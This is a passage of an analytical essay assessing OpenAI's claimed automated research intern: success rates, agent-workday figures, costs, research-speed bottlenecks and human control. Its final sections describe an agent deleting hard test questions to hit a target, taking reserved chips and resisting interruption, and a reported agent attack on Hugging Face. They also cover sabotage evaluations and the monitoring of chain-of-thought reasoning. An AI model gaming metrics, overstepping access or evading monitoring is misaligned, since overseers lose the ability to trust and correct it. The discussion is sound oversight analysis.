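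The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The gap is not very surprising, because an agent monitoring a run has to notice when a number goes wrong, while serving code has to be fast as well as correct and fit into a large system that other people are changing.

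Some press accounts made the agents seem less capable than OpenAI's figures imply. Udinmwen wrote that they "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks. But the agents completed 25% without help, and the other 75% includes tasks they finished after a person stepped in. The Rundown AI's headline, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), also omits that the figure counts only tasks finished without help, and could lead readers to think that the agents failed at the rest.

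Agents could complete many more tasks with a researcher's help than without it. OpenAI states in its September report that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If the share had been exactly half in October, when agents completed 35% of these tasks unaided, they would have completed 70% in all. The real total may well be lower, because fewer successes should need help as the agents improve, but it should still be considerably higher than 35%.

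Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, interpreted the same statistic too harshly when he wrote of engineers untangling a "50% scrap rate" from agents that had run all night. Scrap is discarded work, but OpenAI's figure covers tasks that succeeded, and a researcher may have made only one small correction to each.

It would help to know what the interventions were. A researcher may have told the agent that it had misread the data, which corrects an error, or decided halfway through to test a fifth model, which only changes the task. Some researchers presumably also stepped in because it was quicker than waiting for the agent to find its own mistake. There is also no human baseline to compare with. A good human intern asks questions, and most supervisors would worry about one who worked for eight hours on an ambiguous problem without asking any. An agent that needs help on half of its successful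 day-long tasks could therefore still count as an intern, although most people would not call it an automated one.

### Better agents or better-chosen tasks

Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI cautions that changes in what they assign may account for some of the improvement since March. For example, suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers delegate 20 monitoring tasks and 80 serving tasks, the agents complete about 36% of them. If researchers later delegate 60 monitoring tasks and 40 serving tasks, the agents complete about 57%, although they are no better at either job.

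OpenAI's data show some shift of this sort. Between January and August, agent use grew in every category of research work, and monitoring runs was among those that grew notably. Agents often succeed at monitoring without help, so the shift probably raised the average a little.

It probably doesn't account for most of the gain. In the example, the share of monitoring tasks has to triple to raise the success rate by a factor of 1.6, but OpenAI reports that the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks doubled and the rate for longer ones nearly tripled. Researchers also handed over more high-level and long-running work as the year went on, which would tend to lower the success rate. The agents almost certainly improved, but it is harder to say by how much, because the researchers also got better at using them. After months of daily use, they know better how to write instructions an agent can follow and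 which jobs to keep for themselves, which makes the agents more useful to OpenAI but not more capable.

The choice of tasks has a more serious effect on the level of the success rates, because the rates cover only work that somebody thought worth giving to an agent. If a researcher has ten tasks, delegates the five that seem suitable and gets three back complete, the agent's success rate is 60%, but it has completed only 30% of the tasks. High-level planning made up very little of what agents produced in August, so the rates provide very little evidence of how well agents do it.

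### Tasks worth a few days

The milestone depends most on the longest tasks, but the text of the September report doesn't include a success rate for tasks that would take a person several days, and EconoTimes gives rates only for tasks of up to eight hours. OpenAI does chart success by estimated human time. Its chart of success rates over time leaves out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. This rule is sensible, but it will tend to remove the longest tasks if researchers seldom delegate them.

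In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a drop of about a quarter. If each further doubling of task length had the same effect, they would complete roughly 27% of eight-to-sixteen-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-to-thirty-two-hour tasks, which take a person two to four working days. The same rough calculation for March gives only 4%.

The estimate is less favourable to the agents if a three-day task amounts to three separate one-day tasks. An agent that completes each with a probability of 35% will complete all three unaided only 4% of the time (0.35³). On average, the researcher would have to help with about two of the three. Real projects probably fall between the two estimates, since an agent that has understood a project on the first day is more likely to succeed on the second.

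Both estimates are guesses from two data points, but they suggest that in the autumn of 2026 an agent working alone would usually fail at a multi-day task and sometimes complete it. It would succeed much more often with a researcher checking in and correcting it. That fits OpenAI's definition, which requires a system that can carry out such tasks under human direction but sets no minimum success rate.

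### What 3.1 agent-workdays means

The most widely repeated figure from September was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI added up how long all the agents ran and counted every eight hours as one workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

If a researcher keeps four agents running for 6.2 hours each, the agents run for 24.8 hours in total, or 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays. Running 31 agents for 48 minutes each would give the same figure. The figure measures only how long the agents run, so it would be the same whether they made an important discovery or repeated an experiment with the wrong settings.

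The number of agent-workdays can fall even when the models improve. If OpenAI released a model that did the same work in half the time, and researchers gave it no extra tasks, 3.1 agent-workdays would fall to 1.55. An agent that ran all night without making progress would still add to the total.

Many readers still took it as a measure of output. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (Park, 2026) is a detailed and mostly careful summary for Korean programmers, but the rest of its title puts the agents' labour at 3.1 times that of people. Tunguz describes a market that "hears 3x productivity & expects creative miracles", when a finance director would see only a company paying for a second and third shift. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, addressed the impression that every researcher had gained the equivalent of three more by explaining that 3.1 workdays means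 24.8 hours of running time. OpenAI is partly responsible for the confusion because it wrote of agent-workdays "of effort", and most people think of a day's effort as a day's work.

The figure shows that OpenAI's research organisation no longer uses agents only occasionally. A few enthusiasts trying a new tool for a week couldn't raise the average across the whole organisation that high. But the figure is evidence of how much OpenAI uses agents, and the milestone is about what they can do.

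### What the agents would cost at list prices

OpenAI also values its researchers' agent use at the prices it charges outside customers. According to Park's summary, the median researcher used $0 a day in the first week of January and $601 a day in mid-August. The median was still close to zero in February, according to the chart that Willison reproduced. EconoTimes reports a median of $2,400 a day for October, so it roughly quadrupled in about two months. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 a year for one researcher.

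Researchers at the 90th percentile used far more than this, over $7,000 a day in August and $23,000 in October. A tenth of researchers therefore used at least $23,000 a day in October, although Udinmwen's article says they spend "up to" that amount. The article also describes these amounts as bills, but nobody bills OpenAI for using its own models. Its cost is the computing power, which it could have used for something else and which presumably costs it less than the list price.

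These figures can rise without any increase in work. OpenAI says possible causes of the increase between September and October include greater activity, a move to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. If a researcher gives the same ten tasks to a model that costs twice as much, the valuation doubles even though the amount of research is the same.

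Spending is still some evidence, though weak, that the agents are useful, because a laboratory short of chips is unlikely to let its staff waste so many. OpenAI's researchers also seem to find the agents useful. In a survey for the November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and people answer such questions more boldly than they would act, but researchers who thought the agents were mostly a nuisance would not have given such high figures.

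There is a humbler sign that I find more convincing than the dollar amounts.

OpenAI's researchers now post less often in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have moved. Attendance has also fallen at several teams' troubleshooting sessions, though only one team has stopped holding them. People who need a broken experiment fixed don't care about a milestone, and they would go back to asking colleagues if the agents' answers were no good. However, these are mostly small repairs, not projects that last for days.

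### The definition, clause by clause

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that handles well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

| Part of the definition | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "can carry out" | In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | Met, since OpenAI sets no minimum rate |
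| "well-defined research tasks" | Staff use agents daily for research code, monitoring and troubleshooting | Met, if support work counts as research |
| "under human direction" | Staff choose the tasks and often intervene | Met, and almost impossible to fail |
| "a few days" | OpenAI's own grading and its estimates of human time | Probably met with help, but outsiders can't check it |

The clause about human direction makes the last one much easier to satisfy. A researcher can divide a three-day task into six half-day pieces, give them to an agent one at a time and correct any mistakes. The agent will then have completed a multi-day task under human direction, even though the researcher did the planning and caught the mistakes. OpenAI probably has examples of this already, given how often agents complete half-day and day-long tasks.

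OpenAI has therefore very probably reached the milestone as it worded it in September. Its agents are dependable at some routine jobs, succeed alone at perhaps a third of day-long tasks, and can contribute to longer ones if someone supervises them. They fall short if "automated research intern" means a system that can take on a three-day assignment alone and usually produce sound results. Whether OpenAI has met the October 2025 version of the goal, in which the interns would "meaningfully accelerate" its researchers, depends on whether the agents' activity speeds up research.

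### What an outside test would need

An independent evaluator would have to keep the people who use the agents from choosing the tasks. One way is to list everything a few research teams plan to do in a given month, including work they would normally keep for themselves, and draw tasks from that list at random. The evaluator would also have to settle on one version of the agent in advance and count every result, including uncertain ones.

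The sample should contain many tasks that take a skilled researcher about three days, and the evaluator should time people doing them instead of relying on estimates. Timing one person on each of fifty such tasks would take about 150 working days. Even fifty tasks would measure the agents' success rate only roughly. If the agents completed ten of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 11% to 33%.

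People would have to grade the results, preferably without knowing whether a person or an agent had done the work. Code can pass its tests and still be too untidy to use, or rest on an analysis that doesn't support its conclusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that, in follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when METR judged their results as a whole rather than by an algorithm. The evaluator should also record each intervention and how long the researcher spent on instructions, corrections and checking. An agent that saves three days of work is a valuable intern if it needs half a day of supervision, but not if it needs three days.

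*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. The models had to find the relevant context and use the right tools. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each scored 65%. This is an average over the marking criteria, not the share of tasks completed, and work that meets two thirds of the requirements may still need a lot of repair. When an Epoch researcher had earlier tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task. The results make OpenAI's claim more believable, although Epoch's work is different from training models and the test didn't measure how the agents perform inside OpenAI.

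METR regularly tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. But OpenAI's researchers may use different models, and testing the intern would require access to the company's internal agents, code and computers.

Anthropic has given METR access of that kind, for a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the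 missing material. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, discusses its findings at length in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) without having seen the full version. Outside readers have to trust METR's judgement, though this is still better than having to trust the company's.

OpenAI says it and its competitors should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to Park, its policy blueprint from June would also require independent audits, while letting companies remove trade secrets and security information from what they publish. OpenAI could test the intern and publish the results within those limits. Rivals might learn something from the tasks, but very little from a table showing how many tasks of each length the agents completed, how often people had to step in and how long it took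 to check the work.

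## Would automated research speed up AI progress?

Agents can be busy without speeding up research, and even faster research may not improve models sooner. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new way of filtering training data. The agent's running time counts as activity whatever the result. If the test takes one day instead of four, that research task has become faster. Models improve faster only if the filter works, still works at full scale, and gets into a model sooner than it otherwise would have.

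Activity has grown by far the most. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures it at OpenAI's list prices. Usage that doubled every month for a year would grow about 4,000-fold, far more than anyone expects OpenAI's research to speed up. OpenAI wrote in September that the overall pace of progress probably won't increase as much as its figures for code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

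### Where agents do the work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists the tasks that make up AI research, which makes it easier to see which ones agents have taken over. O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. Its descriptions are too broad for this purpose, so Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI laboratory into six phases and more than sixty tasks.

| Phase | What it covers |
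|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models and other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions |

OpenAI used this list to classify the tokens its coding agents produced. In January 2026, most of the tokens were code for research and infrastructure. High-level planning was still a minimal share in August.

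The token count understates the importance of planning. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while the code for a week of experiments takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small share of the tokens even if agents did all of it. The figure is nevertheless consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities.

Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much of it current AI systems automate. A rating of 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. OpenAI's definition of a research intern fits a rating of about 3, but the automated researcher would need a 4 or 5 on most tasks.

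These ratings are more relevant than a count of tokens, but they are Epoch AI's subjective estimates. Some of the tasks may also disappear instead of becoming automated. For instance, agents that share their records directly might not need the memos human researchers write for one another.

### How the slowest work limits the rest

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and agents learn to do 60 days' worth of it ten times as fast. Those 60 days shrink to 6, but the other 40 remain, so the project now takes 46 days and is about 2.2 times as fast. In general, if agents speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, the speed-up of the whole project is:

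speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the brackets, 1 − f is the time for the unchanged work and f/s is the time for the work that agents speed up, both as shares of the original total. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). With f at 0.6, even agents that worked instantly would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

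| Share of the work that agents speed up | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Instant agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

People who expect rapid progress reply that f will not stay at 0.6. They have a good point, because laboratories have a strong reason to train agents for whatever is still slow. Raising f to 0.9 more than doubles the speed of the project, while making agents another ten times faster at the same 60% adds only about 13%. In the example, the work that agents don't speed up has gone from 40% of the project's time to 87%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

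The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, although researchers often work on a second project while they wait for the first. It also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice, they do more of whatever has become quicker, which can make the benefit look larger than it is. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build without AI, but it isn't very important to the project.

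### What researchers say they gain

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how much AI changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates for value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One question was how many months respondents would have needed to produce the previous month's value without AI, and another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them.

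METR considers value the better guide to how much a person contributes to AI progress, but it has doubts about these answers too. In METR's early 2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on how long their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know about that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

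Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply. The range of 1.4 to 2 is therefore more likely too high than too low for early 2026. Agents have improved considerably since then, and the median respondent expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

The median researcher at OpenAI would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents, which suggests a similar gain. If losing 40% of its staff would slow a team by no more than 40%, agents that exactly offset the loss make the team at most 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). The same reasoning for computing power gives at most 1.4 times (1/0.7). Some researchers may have compared the best agents with weaker ones rather than with none, so the full benefit of AI could be larger.

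### Whether the models improve faster

OpenAI's November report lists three "outputs" of its research: lines of code changed, research experiments, and OpenAI ECI, an index of model capability. Only the index measures the models themselves. Code and experiments are steps towards a better model, but both can increase without producing one, for example if an agent writes 500 lines where a person would have written 50.

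In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, but OpenAI cautions that its computing power also grew significantly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on computing is tripling every year. A researcher with three times as many chips could run three times as many experiments without help from agents.

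Extra computing power can also raise a model capability index. To credit the agents, OpenAI would have to show that its models are improving faster than the extra computing power explains. In November, METR found that AI's help had nearly doubled the rate of improvement at Anthropic. This is better evidence because it concerns the models rather than the researchers' workload. But most of the data behind the finding is secret, and Anthropic's experience may not apply to OpenAI.

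### Why computing power matters so much

An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but each experiment may need chips for hours or weeks. If the 40 unchanged days in the earlier example are all training runs, agents can't shorten them by working faster.

OpenAI's experience in August suggests that its researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on. The company restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers' work on other models grew by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. If people had been the main constraint, more of the chips would have stood idle.

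Even forecasters who expect very fast progress take this limit seriously. *TastyBench* (2025) quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, which predicted "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" unless AI became better at selecting experiments. Agents can't create chips, but they can use them more efficiently by choosing better experiments. A researcher who learns from one experiment what others learn from two has in effect doubled the laboratory's computing power.

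### How well AI chooses experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal* on eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data and making models resist harmful prompts. They keep these tasks secret but published another that they didn't use. In the published task, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The goal is for a small model trained on the selection to predict new text as well as possible, with each language counting equally towards the score. The pool contains about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how often to repeat the Zulu text.

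The AI model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia chip, with up to 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to do the tasks with the same coding agent and limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts became the standard for comparison.

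A model that reaches a certain score in 20 hours of chip time is twice as efficient as an expert who needs 40. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt, including salary.

In the 100-day example, this efficiency would cut the 40 days of training runs to about 17. With the other work taking 6 days, the project would take 23 days and be 4.3 times as fast instead of 2.2. The simple limit of 2.5 doesn't account for this efficiency, but the gain depends on the efficiency on small experiments carrying over to large ones.

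The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, however long they took, has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Models have therefore become much quicker at matching an expert's result, but their ability to surpass it has grown no faster than before.

More reasoning may also replace some of the computing power used for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the total cost rose by 53%. The result is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

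### What the experiment leaves out

With the fixed coding agent, a model's programming doesn't affect its score, but the score also doesn't measure whether the model could do the whole job. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this for one model, Opus 4.8. It was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts when it worked through the separate coding agent and 0.80 times as efficient when it did everything itself, so splitting the work probably made little difference. The experiment also didn't include large training runs or coordination among many agents, which an automated researcher at OpenAI would have to manage.

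A more important limitation is that each task comes with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the experts never had to work without the rule. But the models had a related weakness even when they could see the rule. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

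Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Most people and models combined known methods, which was probably sensible with only 40 hours of chip time.

It would be a more serious problem if agents could find only easy improvements. *Does AI speed up research?* compares AI research to picking apples from a tree. A robot that is cheap to run but reaches only the low branches may pick as many apples as a person, but it leaves all the high ones. As of March 2026, agents could apparently find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labour. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth, because it pursued the same easy improvements again. If this is right, adding thousands of agents would speed up progress only briefly,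 unless newer models could find harder improvements. Progress since March suggests that they can, but the quality of final results has grown slowly, which suggests that their ability to find harder improvements is growing much more slowly than their speed.

None of these tasks required the models to choose a problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that ability by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, only somewhat better than chance, while another researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

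*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers researchers published in the same four fields in 2026. The proposals fell well short of the human standard. The AI agents were better at finding the directions researchers were working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches they went on to use.

Both tests score models on how well they agree with people, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would lower a model's score. But a model that can't recognise the proposals experienced researchers prefer is probably not ready to run a research programme.

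### When progress would feed on itself

Faster research could also speed up later research. Better algorithms raise software efficiency, which is how much a laboratory can get from a given amount of computing power. If AI did all the research, doubling this efficiency would let the same chips do twice as much research. But the next improvement might be harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on which effect is larger.

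Economists describe this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, but the improved AI also works twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as much work as the one before and about 0.7 times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work and twice as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

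| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

With computing power fixed and research fully automated, progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1, though software keeps improving in both cases. The acceleration can't last forever, because the algorithms would eventually be about as efficient as they could be.

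Researchers estimate r by comparing how much a field's software has improved with how much research went into it. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in 2025, centred on about 1.2. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top it would take about 40% less time. The centre is slightly above 1, but the range is too wide to say whether an explosion in software is likely.

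One reason for the uncertainty is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the past, so it is hard to tell how much they would have achieved if it had stayed fixed. If much of the progress came from larger experiments, r is lower than a simple comparison of researchers and results suggests.

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch AI's capability index to study a similar question. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise effective research effort by about 17% for progress to sustain itself. From the gains that people report, they estimate that each point actually raises it by only about 9%, but they didn't count AI's growing skill at choosing experiments.

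Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect. In their data, the efficiency of the best models doubled for every 4.6 points on the index, or about 16% per point. If AI directed all experiments and no research money went to people, progress would then sustain itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still received a third of the spending, progress would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

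This is another form of the earlier bottleneck. An almost automated laboratory may behave quite differently from a fully automated one, so today's modest gains are a poor guide to what would happen once people had little left to do. The calculation also assumes that TasteVal's trend applies to the very large training runs at leading laboratories, an assumption nobody has tested.

### What this means for March 2028

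OpenAI's deadline for the automated AI researcher is 18 months after it announced its intern. If AI makes OpenAI's research twice as fast on average, the company would make as much progress in that time as it would in about three years without AI's help. At 1.4 times the speed, it would make about 25 months' worth. OpenAI took 17 months to get from the first release of Codex to announcing the intern, so another improvement of that size by 2028 is plausible even without much further acceleration.

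Forecasts beyond that depend heavily on which trend continues. If models' efficiency on TasteVal kept doubling every three months from October 2026, a model in March 2028 would be more than 100 times as efficient as the best experts at choosing experiments. At the slower pace of 2023 to 2025, it would be about five times as efficient. The faster trend fits the recent data, but those data cover less than a year.

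Jaffe and Sherburn fed the faster trend into a model built by the AI Futures Project, using estimates that its researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made in August 2026. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models improve at choosing problems as quickly as at choosing experiments. An automated researcher would presumably come before superintelligence, so OpenAI's date is possible even under the original estimate.

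Another result from the same study suggests a slower schedule. Models that could predict how experiments will turn out wouldn't need to run as many, which would help them get around the shortage of chips. So far, they have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. At the present rate, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030, though they don't have to predict this well to do useful research.

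Agents also fall short on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks in November, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's capability index.

Expert opinion has changed so quickly that forecasts soon look dated. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. But the programme also gives four reasons AGI could be a long way off.

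The bottleneck formula also shows why the exact wording of OpenAI's goal matters. If agents did 60% of its research, OpenAI could reasonably say that AI was doing the "significant fraction" that Altman and Pachocki described in June, yet the research would be at most 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI will probably meet that version of the goal by March 2028, since agents already do much of the coding and monitoring. The October 2025 version, a system that delivers larger projects autonomously, requires agents to do much more of the deciding and analysing. Progress on those tasks is harder to measure and, on the evidence so far, slower, so I think meeting that version by March 2028 is possible but not likely.

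## Can people stay in charge of an automated researcher?

For now, OpenAI's staff decide what its agents work on, partly because agents are still poor at deciding for themselves. If agents get better at this, people will stay in control only where the company arranges for it. Pachocki said in March that "you still want people in charge and setting the goals". But being in charge of research also means dividing the goals into smaller ones, approving experiments, judging the results and stopping the work if it goes wrong, and a laboratory could hand all of those jobs to agents while people still set the goals.

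### Who decides what at OpenAI now

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Setting the aim | Staff |
| Choosing subgoals | Staff choose the tasks; agents choose many of the steps within them |
| Approving experiments | Staff decide which ideas to pursue and which to scale up; agents run many of the smaller experiments |
| Judging results | Staff decide which results to follow up; agents do some of the analysis |
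| Stopping the work | Staff, whom automated monitors alert |

OpenAI wrote in September that its staff still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. Those are most of the decisions in the table, but they don't include the choice of subgoals, where agents already have the most freedom. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can ask a question in Codex and carry on with other work while it waits. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where it can and waits only on consequential decisions. Most people would want an assistant to behave this way, but it means the agent judges which decisions are consequential.

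Having a person approve every experiment would be safer, but it soon becomes impractical. Suppose 100 agents each propose one experiment an hour, day and night. That makes 2,400 proposals a day, and if each takes five minutes to read, the laboratory needs 25 people reading proposals for eight hours a day. One or two people could read the most important 5%, but another agent would probably have to pick those out.

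### How a goal produces subgoals nobody chose

Suppose a model gets 100 of the 1,000 questions on a test wrong, and a researcher tells an agent to reduce this 10% error rate to below 7%. The agent reads the wrong answers, finds that many of the questions are badly worded, and adopts the subgoal of cleaning up the test. It deletes 50 questions, 40 of which the model had got wrong. The error rate is now 60 out of 950, or 6.3%, although the model has not improved.

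Nobody chose the subgoal that the agent adopted in pursuing the researcher's goal. The subgoal wasn't absurd, since some of the questions probably were bad and a careful person might have removed a few. The agent could also have tried to get more training data, as the researcher presumably intended, or more chips, which might have led it to take some that another team had reserved. It might even try to keep its training run from being interrupted, because an interrupted run can't lower the error rate.

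The human researcher could forbid these steps in advance only by thinking of each one first. Listing every acceptable step would mean doing much of the planning that the agent was supposed to take over. An automated researcher that works for weeks from a vague instruction will choose many more subgoals than this agent did, so setting its aim will give people less control over what it does.

### Goal alignment and value alignment

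Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment applies to this example. An agent with good goal alignment would realise that the researcher wanted a better model, not just a lower number. It would leave the test alone, or report the bad questions and ask what to do about them.

Value alignment matters when the researcher's wishes don't settle what the agent should do. Suppose the agent finds that the most useful training data contain private medical records. The researcher never mentioned privacy and might even be pleased with the result. An agent with good value alignment would still not use the records, because it follows principles that apply beyond the task. Pachocki admits that the two kinds of alignment overlap, but he considers value alignment more important in the long term.

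He calls generalisation the fundamental challenge. A model learns values in the situations its training covers and then has to apply them in new ones. He also wants future systems to keep human values whether or not they believe people are supervising them. This is hard to test because a model may recognise the test.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would try to sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The institute also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use. A model that can tell them apart might behave well only in the simulation, so good behaviour there would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

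Laboratories use two main approaches to train models for alignment. The first rewards a model when another AI judges that its actions follow written principles. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case but brittle in situations the training didn't cover. His example is the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents respected one limit from their training but violated the spirit of others when they attacked Hugging Face.

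The second approach relies on what the model learned from predicting text. Developers can add documents that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards the kind of well-intentioned character already found in its training data. But later training can undo the effect. If developers reward the model for achieving very hard objectives, it can learn to justify whatever achieves them with good-sounding thoughts. The agent with the test questions might sincerely describe its deletions as "removing ambiguous items". Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model probably showed something similar.

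Both weaknesses are likely to matter more for an automated researcher than for a chatbot, because the researcher will often meet situations its training didn't cover, and OpenAI will have to train it hard on difficult objectives. Still, alignment can improve along with ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal Codex tasks, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But the overview also reports that Astra is harder to monitor, so some of the drop may be due to misbehaviour that went unflagged.

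### Why OpenAI reads its models' reasoning

Pachocki thinks testing alignment methods is arguably more important currently than the methods themselves, because nobody has a good theory of how models generalise. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the chain of thought.

In the error-rate example, the agent might write in its final report only that it had cleaned the test and met the target. But in its chain of thought, it might have written that the target would be easy to reach without the 50 hardest questions. A person or automated monitor reading this could step in before the result misled anyone.

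*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. Because of how today's models work, they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they have difficulty leaving information out of it even when told to. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, considers this a lucky accident and thinks developers could lose the benefit, for example if models began to reason internally instead of in words.

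Besides not rewarding or penalising the model's written reasoning, OpenAI hid it from users when releasing its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid long-term pressure to train on it. If customers read every line, the company would have a strong reason to train the model to make its reasoning presentable.

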